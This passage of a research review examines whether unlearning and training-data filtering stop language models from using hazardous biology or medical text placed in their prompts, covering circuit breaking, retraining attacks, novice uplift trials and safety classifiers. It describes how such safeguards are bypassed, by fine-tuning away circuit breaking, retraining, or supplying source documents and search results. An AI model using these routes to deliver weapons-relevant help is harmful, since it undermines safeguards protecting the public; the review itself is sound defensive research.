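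On TOFU, NPO had lowered Qwen3-8B's open-book score by at least 13%. Several differences between the studies might explain the contrast. Chen and colleagues adjusted only small added components of the network, and their model still gave about half as much of the correct answers as it had before unlearning. Their search results were also worded differently from the training text. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

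NPO interfered more in some other tests. After NPO, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, scored 29.8 on forgotten Harry Potter questions when it had tools, compared with 43.3 for the original model with the same tools. Tools still restored about 70% of what unlearning had removed. A developer could not have predicted from the method's name whether it would block supplied text.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, found instead that scores fell when they gave models a search tool after TOFU unlearning. Across three methods and two models of about eight billion weights, the average score on forgotten authors fell from 29.7 to 12.9. The score on retained authors also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3, which suggests general trouble with tools rather than selective forgetting. One of the models often returned nothing.

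But this is weak evidence about open-book reading. The search files contain no record of the forgotten authors, and Lin and colleagues did not test the original models with the tool, so the tool itself may have caused the decline. When they placed stored notes directly in the prompt, the average score on retained authors rose to 56.8, so the unlearned models could still use notes about authors they were meant to remember.

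All these experiments use small models and mostly ask for single facts, so it is hard to say what would happen with a skill. To perform a skill, a model has to use many parts of a textbook together, so scrambled passages could do more harm than they do to a one-sentence answer. But much of a textbook on a removed subject is ordinary prose and basic explanation that may not resemble the forget set, and the model could read those parts normally. A larger model may also be better at working around a few scrambled passages.

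### Training a model to disregard information

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, train a model to withhold certain information on request while leaving the knowledge in its weights. Their example is a company whose model should share internal information with employees but not with outside consultants.

The operator encloses a word in special markers at the start of the prompt. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the marked word is "Paris" but answer normally if it is "Japan". Training adds two losses together, one for failing to say "forgot" when the marked word is the answer and another for failing to answer the question when it is not.

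On new questions about real authors, the subject of its training, Llama 2 7B said "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. On general facts, it said "forgot" in 92.3% of the cases where it should have, but answered only 42.7% of the other questions correctly. Mistral-7B said "forgot" in only 46.2% of those cases on general facts, but answered 74.4% of the other questions correctly. Plain instructions to disregard the marked information did not work at all.

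Takashiro and colleagues then examined what the models predicted at each layer. The correct answer appeared in the middle layers and lasted until the final one, where "forgot" replaced it. They conclude that the models only pretend to forget. This is acceptable for their purpose, because employees still need the information. But the method requires the operator to control the markers and know which answer to mark. The experiment marks single words, so it does not show that a model would ignore a supplied chapter.

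*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* groups this work with methods that act when someone uses the model. *ICCU*, a more recent method of this kind, needs no training. It turns the forget set into written refusal rules and applies them through a filter or in the instructions that accompany every prompt. Such a rule could apply whether the answer would come from the weights or from a pasted document, but it protects the model only while its operator keeps the rules in place.

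Chen and colleagues come closest to addressing the safety problem, because they train the model itself not to use forgotten information that its tools return. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then train the model in a simulated environment with search tools. On a forgotten subject, the model earns 1 point for a safe refusal, loses 0.5 for searching for the target without finding it, and loses 2 for revealing the answer. On other subjects, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for an unnecessary refusal, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

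This training reduced Qwen3-8B's score with tools from 86.0 to 33.8, only 5.5 points above its score without tools after ordinary unlearning. Its score on related facts it was meant to keep rose from 80.7 to 85.7. Qwen3-4B's score with tools fell less, from 68.6 to 47.5. When the researchers replaced several of that model's search tools with similar ones, its score still fell by more than 17 points.

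These results suggest that a model can learn to ignore supplied information while still being able to read about related subjects. Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, can also block the use of supplied text. But Chen and colleagues warn that their models may still leak part of an answer when a search result states the answer plainly or looks unlike the simulated results. They also assume that an attacker can choose the prompts and tools but does not retrain the model, although anyone with the weights could.

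## Experiments on models that never saw the material

A model trained on filtered data is the closest practical equivalent to the perfectly unlearned model in the tiger argument. Its weights never stored the subject, and it avoids the side effects of approximate unlearning methods such as RMU, which disrupts the model's processing of any text that resembles the forget set. If a filtered model answers correctly once its prompt includes a text on the subject, the answer very probably came from that text.

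A model may still have seen some of the material, because filters miss some of it. OpenAI trained its 2019 model, GPT-2, on documents that were meant to be in English, but a few contained some French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that a suitable prompt could still get the model to produce basic French. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that was meant to be trained only on text from before 1931 but has some knowledge of the United Nations, because newer text got into the collection.

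Filters also remove harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. At those rates, the classifier misses 2 of every 100 hazardous documents, and 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. A filtered model may therefore know slightly more about the removed subject than a perfectly unlearned model would, and slightly less about neighbouring subjects.

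### Training without hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data with a list of technical terms. The less strict version also used a small text classifier. They used Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to extract the terms from the WMDP biology forget set, and trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

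Both versions of the filter removed the same 8.42% of documents from the main training phase. In the final phase, the strict version removed 9.36% of documents. The less strict version removed 4.96%, because it restored documents that the classifier judged harmless. Every model, including an unfiltered baseline, trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice.

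These models are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and did not train any of the models to follow instructions.

Without source material in the prompt, filtering worked well. On questions shown without the rival options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the stricter set of multiple-choice questions, they scored below the baseline but above chance, probably in part because the options still contain clues. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activations to elicit correct answers, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on those without options. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general habits for guessing among options. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects, common sense or passage comprehension.

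The researchers then put 16 solved questions in the prompt. The filtered models still scored below the baseline model given the same examples, and filtering was most effective when the answer options were hidden. This test is close to the control that the hint experiments lacked, but its scores can't be meaningfully subtracted from those of the unlearned Llama or Zephyr models, because the filtered models differ from them in size and training.

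### The same questions with and without the abstract

The central experiment, the open-book test, puts the missing information in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the test's 1,000 questions from abstracts in the WMDP biology forget set. It wrote them to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then answered each question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

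The filtered models and the baseline both did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so a model did not need training on the subject to answer these questions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering cannot stop a model from using harmful information that someone supplies. They report the scores only in a chart, which is precise enough to rank the models but not to calculate an exact recovery ratio R. R probably exceeds 1 because the abstracts contain the answers, but it is less useful than the comparison with the baseline, since a high value would reflect how easy the questions are at least as much as any weakness of the filter.

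The experiment therefore tests reading comprehension rather than learning from the prompt. To test learning in a harmless field, a researcher might give the model a chapter on beekeeping, describe a failing hive that the chapter doesn't mention, and ask what is wrong with it. A filtered model that reads abstracts well could still fail this test.

Even so, the result supports what Shumailov and colleagues had predicted without running an experiment. A small model not trained to follow instructions could take an answer from a text on a subject that its developers had deliberately kept out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for such a text can read it without a model, and that a developer could let only trusted users access such texts.

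### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues found one defence that did interfere with reading. Circuit breaking starts from a finished model and adds small trainable components, in this case at six layers. Training then pursues two aims. Text from the retain set should produce the same activations as before, and text from the forget set should produce activations orthogonal to the original ones, meaning that the two have a dot product of zero. In two dimensions, if a passage originally produced the activations (3, 4), then (−4, 3) would meet the aim:

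3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0

Later layers learned to extract information from the original direction, but the new activations have no component along it. RMU has a similar purpose but pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards one random direction, whereas circuit breaking only requires them to move away from their original direction.

Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, often failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking also made the filtered models more resistant to the 16 solved examples. The two methods complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking stops the model from using it when it appears in the prompt.

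But circuit breaking is much less durable than filtering. Companies often train an open model further on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models showed no gain in biology knowledge. No defence in the study worked once the researchers both changed a model's weights and supplied text in its prompt.

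This matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls any further training, so it could leave circuit breaking in place and check it after each update.

The study did not test whether the protection also stops a model from answering harmless questions about a supplied paper from the removed field. Its general tests cover school biology and the comprehension of ordinary passages. Circuit breaking could make a model fail on harmless questions, as Ling and colleagues found with RMU. The abstracts also came from the collection that researchers commonly use as a forget set, so the block may be weaker on papers written in a different style or on a topic that the collection hardly covers.

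### Supplying a text compared with retraining

Retraining on the missing material is the other way to restore what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. However, the same filtered models could immediately use information from a single abstract placed in their prompt.

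A rough calculation shows the difference in the amount of text. Assume that an abstract has 250 words, or about 330 tokens:

1,000 × 330 = 330,000 tokens
305,000,000 / 330,000 ≈ 920

The 1,000 abstracts together are about 1/900 as long as the retraining text. This comparison overstates the advantage of prompting, because each abstract helps with its own question and someone has to find the right one each time. Retraining is meant to give the model knowledge it can use on any question without anyone choosing a text.

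The two routes also differ in what they require. Retraining needs the weights, some technical skill and a large collection of suitable documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run like O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the harder part. They note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that a collection of truly hazardous material would require more expertise.

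To restore a capability through the prompt, a user needs only a text relevant to the task, not the model's weights or a large collection of texts. Filtering the training data adds little protection against prompting when such texts are easy to find. It hinders both prompting and retraining if the texts are scarce, because both methods require someone to supply the information.

### Later methods of prevention

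Researchers have since developed ways to make a withheld subject harder to restore. Their experiments focus on retraining and provide much less evidence about restoring the subject through prompts.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a biography of a composer describes his last illness in two sentences, a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole biography. A token filter removes only the medical phrases. Rathi and Radford tested this in models with up to 1.8 billion weights, withholding medicine while trying to preserve biology. In one version, the model still sees the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

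Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one does. For the largest model with placeholders, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's own training computation. For document filtering, it was about one-thirtieth. The models with token filtering also scored near chance on two medical exams. Retraining took 13 times as many tokens to undo the placeholder version as to undo RMU, and 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering.

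Their evaluations use held-out text, exam questions, open-ended questions and retraining, but none puts the missing medical material in the prompt. In the open-ended answers, the filtered models repeated medical words from the question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such a model may find a pasted medical article much harder to understand than O'Brien and colleagues' models found their abstracts. The filter used on those models let through any document with only one listed term, so they had probably seen much of the vocabulary in training. A model trained with placeholders would have to learn many of the words from the article itself. If this is right, the capability should be easier to restore through the prompt in the version where the model still sees the medical tokens, and an open-book test of both versions would show it.

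Token filtering also made it easier to train a model when to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. A developer might use this to train a model to refuse prompts containing text on a withheld subject. Such refusals would be imprecise, because the filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

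**Knowledge localization.** Shilov and colleagues let the model train on the unwanted subject but confine what it learns about that subject to a small part of the network. Text labelled as being about the subject can change only that part. They switch that part off for some of the other text, so the model learns to work without it. After training, they set that part's weights to zero.

The method's advantage over filtering is that it handles mislabelled documents better. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part too. In a test that removed Spanish from a small bilingual model, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled, but the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of that number.

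In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took retraining on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as after strict data filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. Their method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The researchers expect it to be as vulnerable as data filtering to text supplied in the prompt, but did not test this.

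Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own removable module. After one training run, the developer can offer the model with virology switched on for some users and off for others. With a module off, the model closely resembles one trained on data with that subject filtered out, and it resists relearning the subject better than models that had it removed after training. The resemblance suggests that it could also use a text supplied in its prompt, though the researchers judge removal by how well a model predicts held-out text, before and after a small amount of retraining.

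**Suppression during training.** In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they also take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At about one billion weights, restoring performance on medical text took 2.09 million tokens of retraining, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as many, but only 0.01% of the text used in the original training. The retraining that Glarou and Jaggi allowed was enough to overcome every method in the study.

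DETER's main experiments do not supply medical text in the prompt, and it is hard to predict what would happen if they did. Gradient ascent on an already trained Gemma model left it almost unable to use an answer stated in its prompt. In DETER, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and may repair this kind of damage. If it doesn't, the method could stop a model from using medical text in its prompt as well as from recalling what it learned in training, with the same risk that it answers harmless questions with nonsense.

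In another attempt to do more than leave the hazardous papers out of training, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite them with false information and added the results to the training data. This was less successful. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but their scores often went up, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess among the multiple-choice options.

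Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. The team withheld viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good on others. When the team withheld only some viral families, performance dropped mainly on those families. This supports the view that a model cannot easily work out certain empirical facts from related ones and must be given them.

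Retraining on the withheld sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues did not test whether giving a model such material as input would also restore performance, but they name this as a possible weakness, particularly for protein models that retrieve related sequences while making a prediction.

| Study | Withheld subject | Largest model | Restoring it by retraining | Supplied material |
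|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion weights | Substantial resistance after 305 million tokens | Tested; models could use the abstracts |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Not among the evaluations |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU | Not tested, but expected to work |
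| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone | Not in the main experiments |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Less than $80 | Not tested, but named as a possible weakness |

The token counts in the table are comparable only within a study. Filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens of retraining in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models and 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues', but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, and a model may make much of that progress by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. Retraining may therefore restore a model's fluency in a subject long before it restores the knowledge that a developer worries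 about.

### Learning to program from a prompt

Levine and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can learn a missing skill. They tested whether models trained only on text from before 1931 could write Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. The prompt contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a description of a new function to write. Each "vintage" model had a modern counterpart with the same design, trained on web pages that included computer code.

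The scoring was generous. A model received credit for a problem if any one of 100 attempts was correct. Suppose a model has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It would still solve about 10% of the problems:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

Even so, the vintage models did far worse than their twins. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies its examples could also make this one-character change by chance in 100 attempts.

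This test is harder than those using the abstracts or Kalamang. A model that has never seen Kalamang has still learned other languages, but text from before 1931 contains no Python and very little about programming. The test corresponds to the case where most of the underlying concepts are missing along with the subject, in which the prompt restored very little.

The experiment could make recovery look harder than it is. The prompts contained a few functions but no textbook to explain what the symbols meant. The vintage models are also generally weaker, partly because their training text comes from scanned pages and is full of transcription errors. In a separate comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model with one hazardous subject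 filtered out of its training data would also have far more knowledge to build on than a model whose training text predates modern computers.

### How model size affects the dilemma

Several of these studies find that filtering has a greater effect in larger models. Roland and colleagues compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions was wider on the withheld subjects but stayed small on other subjects. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine, as did Maiwald and colleagues for viral proteins.

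Filtered models can improve with size and still fall further behind unfiltered ones, because filtering removes more of what a larger model would otherwise have learned. In the protein study, the unfiltered model's score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the two models gained almost exactly the same amount.

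The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to restore by retraining. A larger protein model took more computation and a larger share of its original training text to restore than a smaller one. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share. Suppression during training benefited most from model size. It lasted 3 times as long as filtering alone in a model with 113 million weights, and 20 times as long in one with about one billion.

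Larger models may also be better at using a prompt. Pan and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning new labels, and Kossen and colleagues found the same for telling two writers apart. Among models that lack the subject altogether, the most direct evidence comes from the vintage models, whose programming scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

These two trends pull in opposite directions, and R alone would not show which is winning. Take two invented pairs of models:

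| | Original without the text | Filtered without the text | Filtered with the text | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Large models | 80% | 35% | 55% | 0.44 |

R falls because filtering took more away from the large model. But with the text in the prompt, the large filtered model scores 20 points higher than the small one, and that score matters to a developer who fears misuse. A growing gap between filtered and unfiltered models on closed-book tests could therefore make filtering look safer even as the filtered model becomes more useful to anyone who has the source.

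Most of the measurements that would settle this are missing. O'Brien and colleagues tested supplied text at only one model size, and Levine and colleagues tested several sizes but with only a few examples in the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) sets out a related comparison, in which small models of several sizes answer questions with and without a passage. The researchers know which answers appeared in the training data, so they can test whether a model reads a familiar fact more easily than an unfamiliar one. They can't use this design to test what happens when a whole subject is missing from the training data, because the model will usually have seen plenty of other text on the same topic.

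A fuller experiment would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, give each a textbook on the withheld subject, and ask about cases the book doesn't cover. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released are unsuitable because they can handle only about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, at a time. Developers of leading models are in a better position to run the experiment. Several have said that they filter hazardous material from their training data, but none of the statements that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave precise details of what the company had removed or how it had checked the result.

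## What a model adds for someone who already has the source

A filtered model can use a hazardous text pasted into its prompt, but the user must already have the text. The strongest defence of removal starts from this fact. In a footnote to their open-book experiment, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably offers an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. If so, supplying the text restores the model's test score but gives the user little beyond what the text already provided.

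The recovery ratio R cannot test this argument, because it compares the scores of models. Misuse depends on what people can do:

uplift = (success rate of people with the text and a model) − (success rate of people with the text alone)

Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with a manual, and 12% can do so with the manual and a filtered model. The model's uplift is only 2 points, even if the manual brings its R to 1. If 30% succeed with the manual and the filtered model, the uplift is 20 points, even though everyone already had the manual. If 32% would succeed with the manual and an unfiltered model, that model's uplift would be 22 points, so filtering prevents only 2 points of uplift. The trials described below compare people with and without ordinary models, so they measure uplift but not the effect of removing a capability.

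### Finding and using a text

A novice who has a research paper may not understand its vocabulary or know which details matter, and a model can explain both. The information for a task may also be spread over several papers, which a model can compare and combine. When an attempt fails, the reason often isn't in the paper, but a model can suggest causes from the user's description. These kinds of help rely mostly on general skills that data filtering leaves in place.

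The defence also assumes that the user has to find the text. An agent with a search tool can find it instead, so the user may only need to state a goal. To run the same search, a person would have to know what to look for and recognise a useful result. O'Brien and colleagues also cite research showing that models often behave unsafely when they have retrieval tools.

A filtered model may be worse at finding sources than an ordinary one. If it misuses the subject's vocabulary, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did, it might search for the wrong terms or overlook the right paper. Filtering could therefore hinder an agent that has to find its own sources more than it hinders a model whose user supplies them.

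Search may have helped GPT-5 in one harmless project. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used the model to design more than 36,000 experiments, run by an automated laboratory, on making a fluorescent protein cheaply. They cut the cost to $422 per gram, from a previous record of $698. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the largest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access, a computer and data-analysis tools. But the team also improved two of the laboratory materials at that stage, so it is unknown how much search contributed.

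### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what models add for people with little biology experience. Everyone could use the internet, and some could also use leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

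Overall, accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds.

The exception was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the main paper they needed.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.051 | 0.277 |
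| Questions about human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Part of a biology coding test | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long virology task, with the main paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 |

On the last task, the two groups' scores were statistically similar. Zhang and colleagues think this is because participants were given the paper, so they had to interpret one text instead of searching the literature. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' argument for users who already have the right paper. The results on the other tasks suggest that the argument doesn't extend to users who have only a search engine, because the internet-only group could search the literature on those tasks too and still did far worse.

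This evidence is still weak. No group did the virology task without the paper, so the study does not show how much the paper contributed. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models.

The users limited what the models could contribute. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 0.253, while models alone scored 0.492. Novices may therefore not get the full benefit of a model, even one that reads their documents well. An agent that needs less guidance might reduce this loss.

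### A trial in a laboratory

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. Researchers ran the largest trial of novices in a laboratory to find out whether such a model could help beginners do practical work that they could not otherwise do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an account by a researcher who helped to run the trial.

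*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before the groups were assigned.

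The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

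Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). On cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference narrowly missed significance. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons, so it could be a chance result.

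So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could not have reliably detected even a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rate they observed without models, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a similar new task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with language models, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The data are compatible with a small harm, no effect or a considerable benefit. The researchers chose this analysis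 after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

People with models did get further through the procedures. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked in four of the tasks. This could matter outside the trial, where someone may have more than eight weeks. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and video may convey hands-on technique better than text does.

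The trial measured how much an ordinary model helps people who already have access to the open literature. It didn't test an unlearned or filtered model, or a model given one decisive document. The result is still relevant to removal, because a filtered model with the right text is unlikely to help a user more than an unfiltered model with the same text. For similar novices and models from that time, restoring a removed subject would probably have helped no more than the modest amount seen in the trial.

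That limit doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the tasks into one project. A model might be more helpful with those, or less helpful.

### Bad advice and missing skill

The low success rates could mean that practical skill is the main barrier, or that the models were not good enough. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to examine how much this mattered (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

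The DNA assembly task begins with choosing the right components from a supplied set, which can be done entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 people used the right components, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

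Dividing 12 by 56 gives a success rate of 21% for the practical part, while dividing by 29 gives 41%, so lack of hands-on skill was probably a smaller barrier than it first appeared. But 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues had expected a model to give correct advice at this stage if the user supplied enough context. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, so a new trial might find a greater benefit. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has been published, but test scores also suggest a greater benefit. According to Hindustan Times, recent models working alone score 55% to 61% on the virology troubleshooting test, while experts averaged 22%.

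Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also doubt that inexperience is much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. But the low success rate on the full sequence is evidence against extending the argument to more complicated work.

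Current models still have trouble deciding what to do with the documents they receive. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint. The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent attempted them once, so it gives only a rough idea of the problem's size.

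### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed imprecise statements on filtering from developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic's statement is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests.

An outsider who sees a commercial model explain a pasted paper can't tell, without precise details of the filtering, whether the filtering failed, the developer never filtered that subject, or the model took the answer from the paper. To separate these explanations, the developer would have to report scores for its filtered model and a comparable unfiltered one, each with and without documents.

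Developers have been more open about how dangerous their models might be. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, and it activated stronger protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web. Google warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its threshold for giving dangerous help to novices.

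Some of these judgements draw on tests with people. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran extended trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the results contributed to the stronger protections for Opus 4. They also note that earlier trials were very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. Such a trial can test whether a model helps people plan a task, but measuring the effect of filtering also requires a group that uses an unfiltered version.

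O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. If extensive retraining fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that is evidence that the model lacks it. But their open-book result limits this argument. A developer could claim that the model cannot supply the knowledge itself, but would still have to address what happens when someone else supplies it.

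### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier can act on supplied text because it checks the conversation instead of changing the model's knowledge. An input classifier examines the prompt, including any pasted document, and estimates how likely it is to be part of a harmful request. An output classifier examines the answer. If either classifier's estimate exceeds a threshold, the system can refuse, stop the answer or send the conversation for review. Shumailov and colleagues call for this kind of filtering.

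An input classifier can block a hazardous document before the model reads it, but it may miss a request that contains nothing suspicious. An output classifier can still catch a harmful answer to that request, whether the model took the information from its weights, a document or several harmless facts. With an agent, the developer must also check the pages that its search tool returns, because these enter the prompt after the user's request.

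Choosing the threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 20 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest:

20 × 0.95 = 19 harmful requests flagged
999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless requests flagged

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful. Many of the others may come from students, doctors and researchers, who write about the same subjects. A higher threshold would flag fewer of these users but miss more harmful requests. The classifier also often can't tell two users apart when they paste in the same paper for different purposes.

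O'Brien and colleagues accept that input classifiers can significantly reduce the success of harmful prompts but doubt that they can stop every one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use, but the figure doesn't establish this. Some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and a safeguard may have been right to allow some of the test questions. The figure also describes models from 2025.

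Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers may deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The laboratory trial shows that bad advice can hinder people. But in the example above, a developer who adopted this policy would give false information to about 1,000 harmless users for every 19 harmful ones. Some of the harmless users might rely on it for medical or safety decisions.

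### Access for trusted users

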